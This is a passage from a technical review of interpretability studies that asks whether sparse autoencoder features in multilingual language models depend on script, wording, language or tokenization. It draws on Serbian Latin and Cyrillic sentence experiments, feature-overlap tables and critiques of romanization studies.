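Karne takes the 0.47 as evidence against memorization. The training data might include the same article in both alphabets, and the model could have learned to treat the copies alike, but the data is unlikely to pair one wording in Latin with a different wording in Cyrillic. This is a good argument against memorized sentence pairs, but a weaker one against memorized word pairs, because an original and its paraphrase usually share several words, which the model could match one by one.

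The averages combine models that behave very differently:

| Comparison | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, two alphabets | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Paraphrase, both in Latin | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Paraphrase, both in Cyrillic | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Unrelated, same alphabet (average of the two) | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
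| Unrelated, different alphabets | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

The rise from 0.50 to 0.65 in the first row understates the change, because unrelated sentences came to share fewer features at the same time. The gap in score between the same sentence in two alphabets and unrelated sentences in two alphabets grew from 0.08 in the smallest model to 0.44 in the largest.

Karne concludes that features depend less on the script as models grow, but part of the improvement is probably due to larger models handling Serbian better. In English, the gap between paraphrases and unrelated sentences is 0.28 in both the smallest and the largest model. In Serbian, it grows from 0.10 to 0.29 in Latin letters and from 0.17 to 0.29 in Cyrillic. The smallest model's features barely distinguish related from unrelated Serbian sentences even within one script, and a model that handles both scripts poorly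 can hardly represent them in the same way. Testing a language that all the models handle well would separate the two explanations, but English has no second alphabet in everyday use.

The last two rows of the table also give a rough idea of how much the features respond to the alphabet alone. A feature that fires on all Cyrillic text would be active for both sentences in an unrelated Cyrillic pair but for only one in a Latin-Cyrillic pair, so such features should make the fourth row higher than the fifth. The difference is 0.06 in the smallest model, shrinks with each step up in size, and is under 0.01 in the largest. At the end of a sentence, in the layers that Karne tested, the largest model seems to have almost no active features that respond to the alphabet alone.

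Language affects feature overlap more than script does. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the features of unrelated Serbian sentences in different alphabets overlap by 0.21, while those of unrelated Serbian and English sentences overlap by only 0.16. The Serbian-English overlap is about the same whether the Serbian sentence is in Latin or Cyrillic.

At an overlap of 0.65, some features still differ between the two versions of a sentence in the largest model, and general alphabet features can't account for many of them. The others may be features that depend on both content and script, like the diseases feature that failed to activate only on a Serbian Latin sentence, or features so close to their thresholds that any small change can switch them off.

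### Three hundred sentences, checked by native speakers

For the June study, Karne took 300 sentences from FLORES+, a benchmark of professionally translated sentences. About a hundred came from each of Wikinews, Wikijunior (books for children) and the travel guide Wikivoyage. FLORES+ includes the sentences in English, Russian and Serbian Cyrillic, and a program converted the Serbian text to Latin script.

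The study also paired each sentence with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the English paraphrases and translated them into Serbian and Russian. The unrelated sentences came from the same benchmark, used the same language and alphabet as the originals, and differed from them in length by at most three words. Each sentence had four versions and three conditions, for a total of 3,600 texts.

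Two native speakers of each language checked whether the paraphrases kept the meaning and sounded natural. They accepted 96.0% of the English, 90.7% of the Russian and 70.7% of the Serbian paraphrases without changes, and corrected the rest, typically by changing one to three words. Of the 88 Serbian paraphrases they corrected, 74 had a problem with their meaning.

That error rate is a reason for caution about the March study, in which a different system translated all the Serbian and a language model checked it. It matters less for the June overlaps, because the main comparisons use only the English and Russian paraphrases, and their Serbian sentences come from professional translators.

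Karne ran the texts through all 62 layers of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, using SAEs with 16,384 features and again taking the set of features active at the last token. Three comparisons each change one property: script (Serbian in its two alphabets), language (Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic), or wording (an English sentence and its English paraphrase). A fourth, between an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase, changes all three and keeps only the meaning.

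### From overlaps to numbers of features

Jaccard overlaps are hard to picture, but they convert easily into counts. If two texts each have $n$ active features and share $s$ of them, then $2n - s$ different features occur in total, and

$$J = \frac{s}{2n - s}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{2nJ}{1 + J}.$$

With the average of 22.4 active features that Karne measured at layer 31, an overlap of 0.73 gives $s = 2 \times 22.4 \times 0.73 / 1.73$, or about 19 features. The other comparisons work out as follows:

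| What differs | Texts compared | Mean overlap | Shared features | Unmatched in each text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian Cyrillic and Latin | 0.73 | 19 | 3–4 |
| Wording | English and English paraphrase | 0.63 | 17 | 5 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both Cyrillic | 0.50 | 15 | 7–8 |
| Script, wording and language | English and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 13 | 10 |
| Meaning as well | English and unrelated Russian | 0.13 | 5 | 17 |

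These counts are approximate because the overlaps are averages over all 62 layers, while the 22.4 is for layer 31 only, and because the formula assumes that both texts have the same number of active features.

The script comparison leaves three or four features unmatched in each text. At layer 31, two to three active features per text are borderline, within 10% of their thresholds. Borderline features could explain much of the difference between the alphabets, though nobody has shown that they are the unmatched ones. Comparing how strongly features respond in each script, including those just below their thresholds, would show whether they are.

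The March figures for the largest model suggest the same conclusion. Its overlaps convert to 79% of features shared after a change of alphabet, 67% after a change of wording and 64% after both. If the two changes switched off features independently, only about 53% should survive both (0.79 × 0.67). Allowing for features that fire on almost any Serbian sentence raises the expected figure only to about 56%. The two changes therefore seem to affect largely the same features. This fits borderline features, which drop out whenever the text changes, better than features that detect one alphabet. The estimate is only tentative because it comes from averages over 30 sentences.

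The 0.13 baseline applies only to the English–Russian comparison. Karne's baseline for the script comparison pairs a Serbian sentence with an unrelated Russian one, both in Cyrillic, so they share only the alphabet. The overlap of 0.73 is far above that baseline too. The baseline for the language comparison pairs a Serbian sentence in Cyrillic with an unrelated Serbian one in Latin letters, so they share only the language.

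### Do the shared features represent meaning?

The English–Russian comparison is the most informative about meaning because the two texts have few words or letters in common. They still activate about 13 of the same features, seven more than unrelated sentences do. An SAE dictionary that only detected tokens and alphabets could not produce this result.

Karne slightly overstates the case in describing these pairs as sharing nothing but their content, since both sentences often use the same digits and much of the same punctuation. The unrelated partners have similar lengths, but Karne didn't match them by subject. A sentence from a news report might be paired with one from a travel guide, in which case a feature for news in general would count as evidence of shared meaning. So some of the seven extra features may represent only the broad topic or the kind of text. The benchmark includes topic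 labels, so a stricter baseline could use unrelated sentences on the same topic. The remaining gap would measure how far the features distinguish one event or statement from another.

The script comparison has higher overlap but is weaker evidence that features represent meaning, because its two versions contain the same words in the same order. An overlap of 0.73 shows that most active features don't depend on the alphabet, but they could still depend on the specific words or their order rather than on meaning.

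### How the overlap changes through the layers

The averages also hide differences between the layers. When only the alphabet changes, the overlap stays high through most of the network and drops sharply near the output. When the language changes, the overlap is high in the early layers and declines through the second half. Changing the wording has roughly the same effect in every layer.

The English–Russian overlap follows a different curve. It falls in the first layer or two, climbs to a peak of 0.57 in the lower-middle layers, and then declines. It probably falls at first because most sentences end in the same full stop, so almost any two activate similar features until attention has brought in the rest of the sentence. By the time the overlap rises again, the features reflect the content. If each text has 22 active features at the peak, as at layer 31, the two share about 16 of them.

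Karne relates this peak to earlier research on multilingual models, which found that sentences with the same meaning in different languages converge in the middle layers before the model prepares its output. The sharp drop for scripts near the output would fit this account, because many of the last-layer features that Sun and colleagues studied promote particular letters.

Karne is cautious about this explanation because of the baselines. If the last layers contained many features for Cyrillic output in general, unrelated Serbian and Russian sentences in Cyrillic should share more features there than in earlier layers, but their overlap stays roughly flat. The features could still be specific to particular letters or words, which unrelated sentences would seldom have in common. Karne didn't test this. The lower-middle layers are the best place to start looking for features that work across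 languages and alphabets.

### Whether the result depends on the SAE or the model

The pattern held when Karne repeated the analysis on the same model with SAEs of different widths and sparsity levels, and also in the 1-billion and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3. Consistency across SAEs matters because the two studies used different ones and found somewhat different overlaps for the same model, 0.65 in March and 0.73 in June. The March study used a wider dictionary, denser active sets and shorter sentences, and covered only a few layers, so the gap could have several causes.

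Karne also checked the choice of position by averaging over all the tokens in a sentence instead of using only the last one. The comparisons stayed in the same order but were no longer clearly separated from their baselines, so Karne used the last token throughout, as in the March study. This is reasonable, but it means the headline figures come from the method that gave the clearest separation. Using the last token also raises other problems, which the next section discusses.

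The only test outside the Gemma family used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with SAEs from a separate project, Llama Scope. Karne reports the same general pattern, but the overlap between the two Serbian alphabets was only 0.48. This means the two versions of a sentence shared about 65% of their active features in Llama, compared with 84% in Gemma.

The model, its size, its tokenizer and the SAEs all changed, so the reason for the lower figure is unclear. Size alone probably doesn't explain it, because the Gemma models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters in the March study had overlaps of 0.57 and 0.62, though again with different SAEs. Karne writes that script has "strikingly little effect" on the active set, but the Llama result is a reason to limit that claim to Gemma.

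All of this evidence comes from one author. The June study corrects several weaknesses of the March study, but it reuses much of the same method and isn't an independent replication. Karne has released the June sentences and code, so another group could fairly easily repeat the test with other models and SAEs.

### Does script matter less than wording?

In the March study, Karne highlighted that changing the alphabet affected the features less than paraphrasing did. The average difference was small, with an overlap of 0.58 after changing the alphabet and 0.54 after paraphrasing, and its direction depended on model size. In the smallest model, changing the alphabet had the larger effect, with an overlap of 0.50 compared with 0.60 to 0.63 for Serbian paraphrases. The two effects were about equal at 1 billion parameters. Paraphrasing had a clearly larger effect only from 4 billion parameters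 upwards, and the gap reached about 0.15 at 27 billion.

The June study found overlaps of 0.73 for script and 0.63 for wording in the largest model, a gap of 0.10, or between one and two features out of 22. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Karne measured the effect of script in Serbian and the effect of wording in English. The March data suggest this matters little, since English paraphrases in the same model had an overlap of 0.48, only slightly below the 0.50 to 0.51 for Serbian paraphrases. Using Serbian for both would probably narrow the June gap a little without reversing it.

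A harder problem is that paraphrases differ in how much they change a sentence. Converting a sentence to Cyrillic always changes the whole alphabet, but a paraphrase may replace one word or rearrange the entire sentence. Karne kept only paraphrases that scored at least 0.80 for similarity to the original, as measured with a separate language model, LaBSE, and required the English ones to be within 30% of the original's length. Lighter paraphrases would presumably have less effect than a change of alphabet, and freer ones more. The ranking of script and wording therefore holds only for paraphrases of roughly this kind.

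Rewording a sentence can also change which word comes last, which transliteration never does. In the example from the native speakers' instructions, "The committee voted to approve the budget on Tuesday" became "On Tuesday, the committee approved the budget by vote", so the last word changed from "Tuesday" to "vote". Since Karne looks only at the end of the sentence, some of the effect attributed to wording could come from this change in word position.

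Where the ranking holds, paraphrasing a sentence changes its active features more than transliterating it does, which shows that the features are more sensitive to the choice of words than to the choice of alphabet. Karne says this later in the March study, but suggests in the abstract that features prioritize meaning over the form of the writing. The ranking alone doesn't show this, because a good paraphrase also keeps the meaning. If the features tracked meaning alone, neither paraphrasing nor transliteration would have much effect, and the overlap would be close to 1 in both cases. Some of the unmatched features may also correctly register small differences in meaning between a sentence and its paraphrase.

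Both studies only record which features are active together. A feature that fires on both the Latin and Cyrillic versions may have no influence on what the model writes next, while one of the few unmatched features may have a large influence. To find out, a researcher would have to switch features off, or copy their activations from one version to the other, and measure how the model's output changes. Neither study includes such experiments, though Karne names them as a next step in the March study.

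## How much of the difference between scripts comes from the tokenizer?

The number of tokens seems to explain very little of the difference in features between Serbian's two alphabets. In Karne's June study, sentences whose token counts differed more between the alphabets had only slightly lower feature overlap than the rest. But the tokenizer affects more than the number of tokens, and its other effects are harder to measure.

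Suppose a tokenizer splits *sneg.* ("snow", with the full stop) and *снег.* as follows (another invented example):

| | Latin | Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|
| Split | sne·g·. | с·не·г·. |
| Number of tokens | 3 | 4 |
| Cuts inside the word | after *e* | after *с* and *е* |
| Tokens that make up the word | sne, g | с, не, г |
| Last token | . | . |

Each of these properties can affect the features. Extra tokens put more positions between a word and the point where a researcher reads the features. Where the tokenizer splits a word determines how early in the word the model can recognize it. The tokens determine which embeddings the model starts from. If the researcher reads the features at the full stop, the current token is the same in both versions, no matter how much the words differ.

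### The number of tokens

Karne used the 300 Serbian sentences from the June study to test the effect of token counts. For each sentence, Karne subtracted the Latin token count from the Cyrillic one and compared the difference with the feature overlap, averaged over all layers. The Cyrillic version had 5.4 more tokens on average. The middle half of the differences lay between 3 and 8, and the full range was −3 to 19. The correlation with overlap was −0.172, so differences in token count account for about 3% of the variance in overlap (0.172² ≈ 0.03).

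With 300 sentences, a correlation of this size is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003), but the estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.28 to −0.06, which corresponds to a range from under 1% to about 8% of the variance.

These figures also give a rough estimate of the overlap if both versions had the same number of tokens. The average difference of 5.4 tokens is 1.5 standard deviations above zero. Extending the regression line to a difference of zero would raise the overlap by 1.5 × 0.172 standard deviations, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. Even if the overlap's standard deviation were as large as 0.10, the average overlap would rise only from 0.73 to about 0.76.

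Karne found no relationship between differences in token count and the number of active features (r = 0.027), so longer token sequences don't seem to produce feature sets of unequal size. This matters because sets of unequal size can't overlap fully. If one version had 20 active features and the other 30, their overlap would be only 20/30, or 0.67, even if the larger set contained every feature in the smaller one.

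One weakness is that the difference in token count tends to grow with sentence length, and long sentences may have higher or lower overlap for other reasons. Dividing the difference by the number of words would remove most of this effect.

The equivalent check in the March study is weaker. Karne found a correlation of 0.055 (p = 0.188) and concluded that tokenization could not explain the results. Those figures imply about 570 data points, but the study had only 30 sets of sentences. The analysis probably counted each pair once for every model and layer, which treats repeated measurements of the same sentences as independent and mixes models with very different overlaps. The two versions also differed by only one or two tokens on average, which left little variation to correlate.

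### Why the correlation says nothing about token identity

A correlation across sentences can detect only effects that vary from one sentence to another. In every Serbian pair, the words consist of entirely different tokens in the two alphabets. Suppose this alone lowered the overlap by 0.2 in every pair, from an average of 0.93 to 0.73. The correlation with token count would not change, because subtracting a constant from every value doesn't affect a correlation.

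The 3% therefore refers to variation between sentences, not the 0.27 by which the average overlap falls short of 1. The data support a conclusion only about the number of tokens, which is narrower than Karne's claim that the weak correlation rules out tokenization as the driver of the overlap.

Some features respond to particular Cyrillic tokens. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) lists a feature in a model's first layer whose automatic description mentions single Cyrillic letters, especially at the start of sentences. Its example tokens include "О", "на" and "Г". Such a feature could fire on a Cyrillic sentence and never on its Latin version, whether or not the two have the same number of tokens.

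Digits and punctuation marks are the same tokens in both alphabets, so some sentences share more tokens with their transliterations than others do. Correlating the share of identical tokens with feature overlap would be an easy partial test of the tokenizer's effect, although that share would vary only within a narrow range.

### The full stop at the end

Both of Karne's studies read the features at the last token of the text. Karne's list of features that failed in one Serbian alphabet includes 20 of the June study's sentences, in English. Nineteen end in a full stop, and the other ends in a full stop followed by a quotation mark. Transliteration doesn't change punctuation, so wherever the Serbian translation also ends in a full stop, both versions end in the same token. Twenty illustrative sentences can't establish the exact rate for all 300, but most probably end in the same token in both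 alphabets. Karne's analysis of tokenization covers only token counts, not this shared final token.

Unrelated sentences also end in the same token, the full stop, which raises the random baseline. The overlaps in the previous section imply that an English sentence shares about 5.2 active features with an unrelated Russian one, even though they differ in language, alphabet and intended subject. Some of these features probably respond to the full stop or to the end of any sentence. If the same 5.2 are among the 18.9 features that the two Serbian versions share, leaving them out gives 13.7 shared features out of 17.2 per text, which lowers the overlap from 0.73 to 0.66. The full stop may therefore inflate the overlap a little, but it can't explain most of it.

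Karne examined features that had content labels and fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. In about 22% of cases at layer 16 and about 5% at layer 53, the feature also fired on an unrelated English sentence. This could be because some features partly respond to sentence endings, or because some represent very broad subjects. The layer 16 estimate is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 8% to 32%.

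The more serious problem is that the overlap was measured at the full stop, which is the same token in both scripts. Dooms and Wilhelm found in older models that the current token can account for much of an activation. The overlap of 0.73 therefore measures how much the alphabet still matters when the current token is identical. The overlap could be considerably lower on the words themselves, where the SAE has to represent different tokens, such as the "g" at the end of *sneg* and the "г" at the end of *снег*.

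Karne tried combining all the tokens of a sentence instead, but taking the maximum produced overlaps near 1, and averaging gave erratic results across layers. This may be because an SAE learns from the activations of single tokens, so an average of many activations is unlike anything in its training data. *SLAM* (2026), which uses SAE features to detect sentence structure, encodes each token separately and averages the features afterwards.

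If Karne had encoded each token before combining the results, averaging and taking the maximum would have given identical active sets, because a feature's average and maximum are both above zero whenever it fires on at least one token. The results differed, so Karne must have combined the activations before encoding them for at least one method, unless the two methods used different cutoffs. The poor results from averaging are therefore weak evidence about how the features behave on the words.

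*Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) analyzes each word at its first token, because averaging over all of the word's tokens might dilute the signal. This may suit a study of parts of speech, but it is a poor choice for comparing scripts, because a model can't recognize a word split into several tokens until it has read past the first.

Comparing features at the last token of each word would be better. Transliteration keeps the words in order, so a program can pair them and compare the features at "g" with those at "г". A researcher could then compare the overlap at these positions with the overlap at punctuation marks and digits inside the sentence. The difference would give a first estimate of how much the current token contributes.

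### Counting features on every token

In 2026, a community project measured features across whole texts in 61 languages. Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya* describes the project, which studied Tiny Aya, a 3.35-billion-parameter model designed for more than 70 languages. The project trained one SAE with 16,384 features on layer 28 of 36 in each of the model's four regional versions. It then ran about 1,000 parallel sentences per language through each version and sorted the features by where they fired.

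In the version meant for all regions, about 76% of the features were universal, meaning they fired broadly across scripts. About 6% (975 features) fired mainly in one script, 1.4% fired mainly in one language, and the remaining 16% were mixed. The other three versions gave similar results, with 717 to 844 script-specific features each.

These shares suggest that Tiny Aya uses mostly the same features for all scripts at this layer, but a "universal" feature doesn't necessarily capture a meaning shared across scripts. A feature for full stops would also count as universal. According to the project, its SAEs have about 140 active features per token in use, compared with a training target of 64, and the extra weak activations push some features into the universal group.

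Script and language are also hard to separate in this data. One of the project's examples of a script-specific feature fires on nearly all Thai text, but hardly any other language uses the Thai script, so the feature may respond to the language instead. Serbian is written in both Cyrillic and Latin, so running the same test on Serbian text in each alphabet would avoid this ambiguity, and it would be easy to add.

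In the project, Irish had about 645 active features per token, English 143 and Gujarati only 90. Cohere Labs argue that this gap isn't mainly due to tokenization, because languages that the tokenizer splits more finely tend to have slightly fewer active features per token (rank correlation −0.16). With 61 languages, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about −0.4 to 0.1, which is compatible with no relationship or a moderate negative one.

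This argument holds only if finer splitting increases the number of features per token, but it could just as easily reduce it. A token that completes a word gives the SAE a whole word to represent, while a token in the middle of a word may give it little more than a letter. If so, the tokenizer would cause finely split languages to have fewer features per token. The most finely split languages in the data, those of South Asia, do have the fewest.

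The project's own figures make this plausible. Gujarati has 90 features per token and about 74 per character, so its average token is 1.2 characters long. European languages have more features per token but only about 30 per character. If a sentence has about as many characters in Gujarati as in a European language, the Gujarati version activates more than twice as many features in total, counting repeats.

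Irish uses the Latin alphabet but has about 223 features per character, far more than other European languages. Its tokens average 2.9 characters, which isn't unusually short compared with Gujarati tokens. Tokenization can therefore hardly explain the high count, and Cohere Labs leave open whether the cause lies in the model or the SAE.

The claim that the gap isn't due to tokenization therefore holds up fairly well for Irish but not for Gujarati. This is nearly the opposite of the project's own assessment, which presents the gradient among the other languages as its most reliable finding and the Irish result more cautiously. Because the sentences are translations of each other, counting the distinct features each sentence activates would avoid dividing by tokens, which depend on the tokenizer.

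### Splitting the same word differently

Researchers can test the effect of tokenization directly by splitting the same text in different ways. A tokenizer gives every word one standard split, but its vocabulary usually allows others, called non-canonical tokenizations. For example, "cat" is normally a single token but could also be split into c·at or c·a·t.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested three chat models on 20 benchmarks with text split in ways the models had never encountered in training. They used either a random finer split or single characters. The models kept most of their usual performance:

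| Model | Random split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Performance fell as the splits became finer, and the models that scored best with normal tokenization lost the least. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) offers the explanation that models given single characters reconstruct the usual tokens in their internal activations and continue from there. If so, features in middle layers should depend less on how the text is split than features in early layers.

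Good benchmark scores on unusually split text don't prove that the same features are active. No SAE study seems to have used non-canonical tokenization, although much of what one would need already exists. Running Busigin and Pinter's activations for whole and artificially split words through an SAE would show which features depend on the split. Llama 3.1 8B is a good candidate because it has public SAEs and performed fairly well on unusual splits.

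Such a study would have to account for the possibility that models process oddly split words as misspellings. Zheng and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to repeat oddly split words, and both the chat model and the base model (the version before chat training) succeeded more than 90% of the time. They also showed the models a real misspelling next to a correctly spelled but oddly split version of the same word and asked which was misspelled. The base model was right 48.2% of the time and the chat model 55.8%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Features for spelling mistakes might therefore fire on oddly split text and lower the overlap, even though the meaning and script are the same.

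How a researcher chooses the splits also matters. One common method, BPE-dropout, randomly skips some of the tokenizer's merges. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) sampled 50,000 splits this way with Llama 3's tokenizer and found a strong bias towards certain splits of a word. Choosing uniformly among the possible splits, as Zheng and colleagues did, avoids this bias.

Using a model trained on several kinds of splits would probably reduce the problem with misspellings. *Nested Byte-Level Vocabularies Are Cheap to Deploy and Expensive to Share* (2026) trained one to work with vocabularies of different sizes. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, it needed 1.46 bits to predict each byte of text, compared with 1.93 for a model trained with BPE-dropout and 2.37 for an ordinary model (lower is better). With its full vocabulary, it was 3.44% worse than the ordinary model. An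 SAE trained on its activations could be used to compare coarse and fine splits when the model was trained on both.

### Changing the script and the cuts separately

Karne's Serbian sentences would allow a two-by-two experiment with an existing model. A researcher would run each sentence in both alphabets, once with the usual split and once letter by letter:

| | Usual split | Letter by letter |
|---|---|---|
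| Latin | sne·g | s·n·e·g |
| Cyrillic | с·не·г | с·н·е·г |

Comparing the two versions in a row shows the effect of segmentation within one alphabet. Comparing the versions in the left column repeats Karne's test. In the right column, the two words have the same number of tokens and the same cuts, so only the letters differ. (The Latin digraphs *lj*, *nj* and *dž* would have to stay whole to match the single Cyrillic letters.)

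Suppose the feature overlap between scripts is 0.73 with the usual tokenization. If it rose to 0.90 when the text in both scripts was split into single letters, tokenization would seem to account for most of the gap, whereas no change would mean that tokenization matters little. The comparison needs a baseline of unrelated sentences also split into letters, because any features for misspellings would fire on both versions and raise the overlap.

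A less disruptive variant would change the tokenization of only one version. If the Cyrillic word has the tokens с·не·г, the researcher could split the Latin word into s·ne·g to match. This works wherever the vocabulary contains those pieces. In every variant, the researcher should read the features at the last token of each word as well as at the full stop.

Byte-level models don't hold segmentation fixed. A Serbian Cyrillic letter takes two bytes, and the first is always D0 or D1, so the text has about twice as many units as it would in Latin script, and nearly every letter explicitly marks the script. Land and Arnett propose an encoding that removes the penalty for scripts with longer byte sequences, but it builds its initial tokens from each character's Unicode script and category, so it also marks the script explicitly. A character-level model would be more suitable.

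Even a perfect two-by-two experiment can't separate script from token identity, because changing the script also changes the tokens. A text model receives token numbers rather than the shapes of letters, so Cyrillic in its input is a group of tokens that tend to occur together. A researcher can still test whether a feature depends on one of these tokens or on the whole group.

Scripts also differ in how much training text they have. To separate this effect, a researcher could train a small model on text in which half the documents use a duplicate set of token IDs. Both halves would be split into tokens the same way and have the same token frequencies, so any difference in features between them would come from token identity alone. Making one set rarer would then show how much having less training text adds to that difference.

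Some existing models come close to controlling for training data. In *One Script Instead of Hundreds?*, Ebing, Keller and Glavaš (2026) trained small models on six languages in their usual scripts and in Latin letters. For each language, they used the same documents and computing budget for every version, and trained a separate tokenizer on each version, so romanized text was not unusual input for the romanized models. Across five tasks, models trained on the usual scripts averaged 79.7, and those trained on the simpler of two romanizations averaged 78.4. Most of the loss came from Chinese and Japanese.

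These models have no SAEs yet, and training a separate SAE on each would not be enough. Feature 17 in one SAE does not correspond to feature 17 in another, so their sets of active features can't be compared directly. Cohere Labs had the same problem with the four versions of Tiny Aya and plans to train a single SAE on several models at once. The same method could compare a Russian model with its romanized counterpart, each using a tokenizer suited to its alphabet.

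## Why does romanized text seem to activate different features?

*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, by Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, reports that rewriting Hindi in Latin letters replaces most of the features that mark a text as Hindi. It reports the same for other languages with non-Latin scripts and concludes that models process different scripts largely separately. However, Karne's Serbian sentences kept most of their active features when the alphabet changed.

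The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies counted different features. Karne counted every feature that was active at the end of a sentence. Verma and colleagues counted only features that fire throughout the text of one language or a few, which excludes nearly all features for particular subjects. Other differences, such as the unfamiliar spelling of romanized text, probably matter too, but nobody has measured how much.

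### How SAE-LAPE selects features

Verma and colleagues chose their features with SAE-LAPE, a method from *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, by Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues. SAE-LAPE adapts language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which Tang and colleagues developed in 2024 to find language-specific neurons.

The method runs text in several languages through the model. For each feature $j$ and language $k$, it calculates a firing rate $p_j^k$, the share of that language's tokens on which the feature is active. It then divides each rate by the sum of the feature's rates in all the languages,

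$$q_j^k = \frac{p_j^k}{\sum_m p_j^m},$$

and computes the entropy of the resulting values:

$$H_j = -\sum_k q_j^k \ln q_j^k.$$

The entropy is zero if the feature fires in only one language, and highest if it fires equally often in all of them.

A feature that fires on 60% of Hindi tokens, 1% of Russian tokens and 1% of English tokens has normalized values of 0.968, 0.016 and 0.016. Its entropy is about 0.16 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A feature that fires on 2% of the tokens in each language has normalized values of one third each, and its entropy is ln 3, or 1.10 nats, the maximum for three languages.

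Entropy depends only on the ratios between the rates, so a rare feature can score as well as a common one. SAE-LAPE therefore also requires a feature to be active on more than 10% of the tokens, and in at least 98% of the examples, of at least one language. Here are four invented features, assuming that those with a rate of 60% also fire in nearly every example:

| Hindi | Russian | English | Entropy | Outcome |
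|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1% | 1% | 0.16 | Selected for Hindi |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.10 | Rejected as shared |
| 2% | 2% | 2% | 1.10 | Rejected as shared and too rare |
| 3% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.16 | Rejected as too rare |

The last feature is as specific to Hindi as the first, but it fires too seldom to qualify.

Another cutoff determines which languages a feature belongs to. Andrylie and colleagues assign a feature to every language in which its firing rate is at least 50% of its highest rate, and keep only features assigned to a single language. Verma and colleagues raised the cutoff to 80%, which makes it easier for a feature to count as specific to one language. A feature that fires on 60% of Hindi tokens and 40% of Marathi tokens belongs to both languages under the 50% rule but only to Hindi under the 80% rule. In some analyses, Verma and colleagues also included features that a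 few languages share.

Andrylie and colleagues selected only 540 of about two million features in Llama 3.2 1B, an average of 36 for each of their 15 languages, spread over all the layers. The automatic descriptions of two English features from the last layer, for example, concern general ways of writing or speaking rather than particular subjects. One mentions numbers, dates, conjunctions and punctuation in formal writing, and the other mentions filler words and discourse markers in conversation.

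Among those 15 languages, Hindi, Thai and Korean each use a script that no other language uses. A feature for Devanagari and a feature for the Hindi language would therefore have the same firing rates, and SAE-LAPE would select both as Hindi features. Romanizing the text is a way to tell the two features apart.

### What romanization changed

Verma and colleagues took FLORES+ sentences in eleven languages (Hindi, Marathi, Bengali, Urdu, Russian, Bulgarian, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Spanish and English) and romanized them by rule with ICU, a software library for Unicode text. One romanized version kept the diacritics, such as the line over ā, and the other removed them. They ran the feature selection separately on the native text and on each romanized version, then measured the Jaccard overlap between the resulting lists. They used a similar method for individual neurons.

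In Llama 3.2 1B, the lists for native and romanized text typically overlapped by less than 0.3, for both neurons and SAE features. The overlap was higher for Spanish, which already uses Latin letters. The lists for romanized text shared almost nothing with the lists for English, so the model doesn't seem to process romanized Hindi as a kind of English.

Romanized Hindi and English could still share many features despite their near-zero overlap, because SAE-LAPE selects features that distinguish languages and so tends to leave out those that languages have in common. For example, a feature that fires on 60% of English tokens and 40% of romanized Hindi tokens would count as English only.

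Verma and colleagues repeated the main experiments on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and the overlap stayed low. For the two Llama models, they report an average overlap of about 0.11 at 1 billion parameters and 0.25 at 8 billion. If the two lists in each comparison are equally long, the share of features in common rises from about 20% to 40%. They stress that 0.25 is still low. The increase is in the same direction as the one Karne found in larger Gemma models, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

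Removing diacritics from the romanized text also changed many of the selected features, even though both versions use Latin letters. The feature lists for these two versions overlapped only slightly more than the native and romanized lists did. Verma and colleagues take this as further evidence that small changes in writing lead to different features, and it may be. But the script didn't change, so the result is evidence against calling these features script-bound. Token-bound features would explain it better, because a word with ā and the same word with a can split into different tokens. A selection method that gives unstable lists would also explain it better.

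Verma and colleagues argue that tokenization can't be the whole explanation, because the overlap remains low well beyond the early layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, SAE feature overlap was low at every depth, while neuron overlap rose to about 0.3 around layer 9. In Gemma 2 2B, both rose in the middle layers. However, Dooms and Wilhelm found that the current token still accounts for much of the activation in deep layers, so a difference caused by tokens could last through much of the network.

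### Shuffling the words

In another experiment, Verma and colleagues kept the script and spelling but shuffled the words in each sentence. The feature lists changed much less. For languages with distinctive scripts, the overlap between the original and shuffled versions was often above 0.7. In Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap was lower for the SAE features of several Latin-script languages, possibly because these languages share many tokens and the model has to rely more on word sequences to distinguish them.

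The selected features therefore depend little on word order. A feature could fire on 10% of a language's tokens by responding to the language's script, common word endings or most frequent words, and shuffling the words preserves all of these.

The shuffling may have changed little in some languages. The paper describes randomly permuting the words within each sentence, but not how the words were separated. Chinese, Japanese and Thai don't put spaces between words, so splitting the text at spaces would have left many of those sentences nearly intact. Korean and Russian do use spaces, and their lists were also stable, so the general finding probably holds.

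The shuffling results also roughly indicate how stable SAE-LAPE is when the script stays the same. At 8 billion parameters, the average overlap was about 0.60 after shuffling and 0.25 after romanization. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the shuffling experiment added sentences from two other datasets, and more text should give more stable lists. Even so, 0.60 is a better reference point than 1 for judging the romanization result.

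### Do the models understand romanized text?

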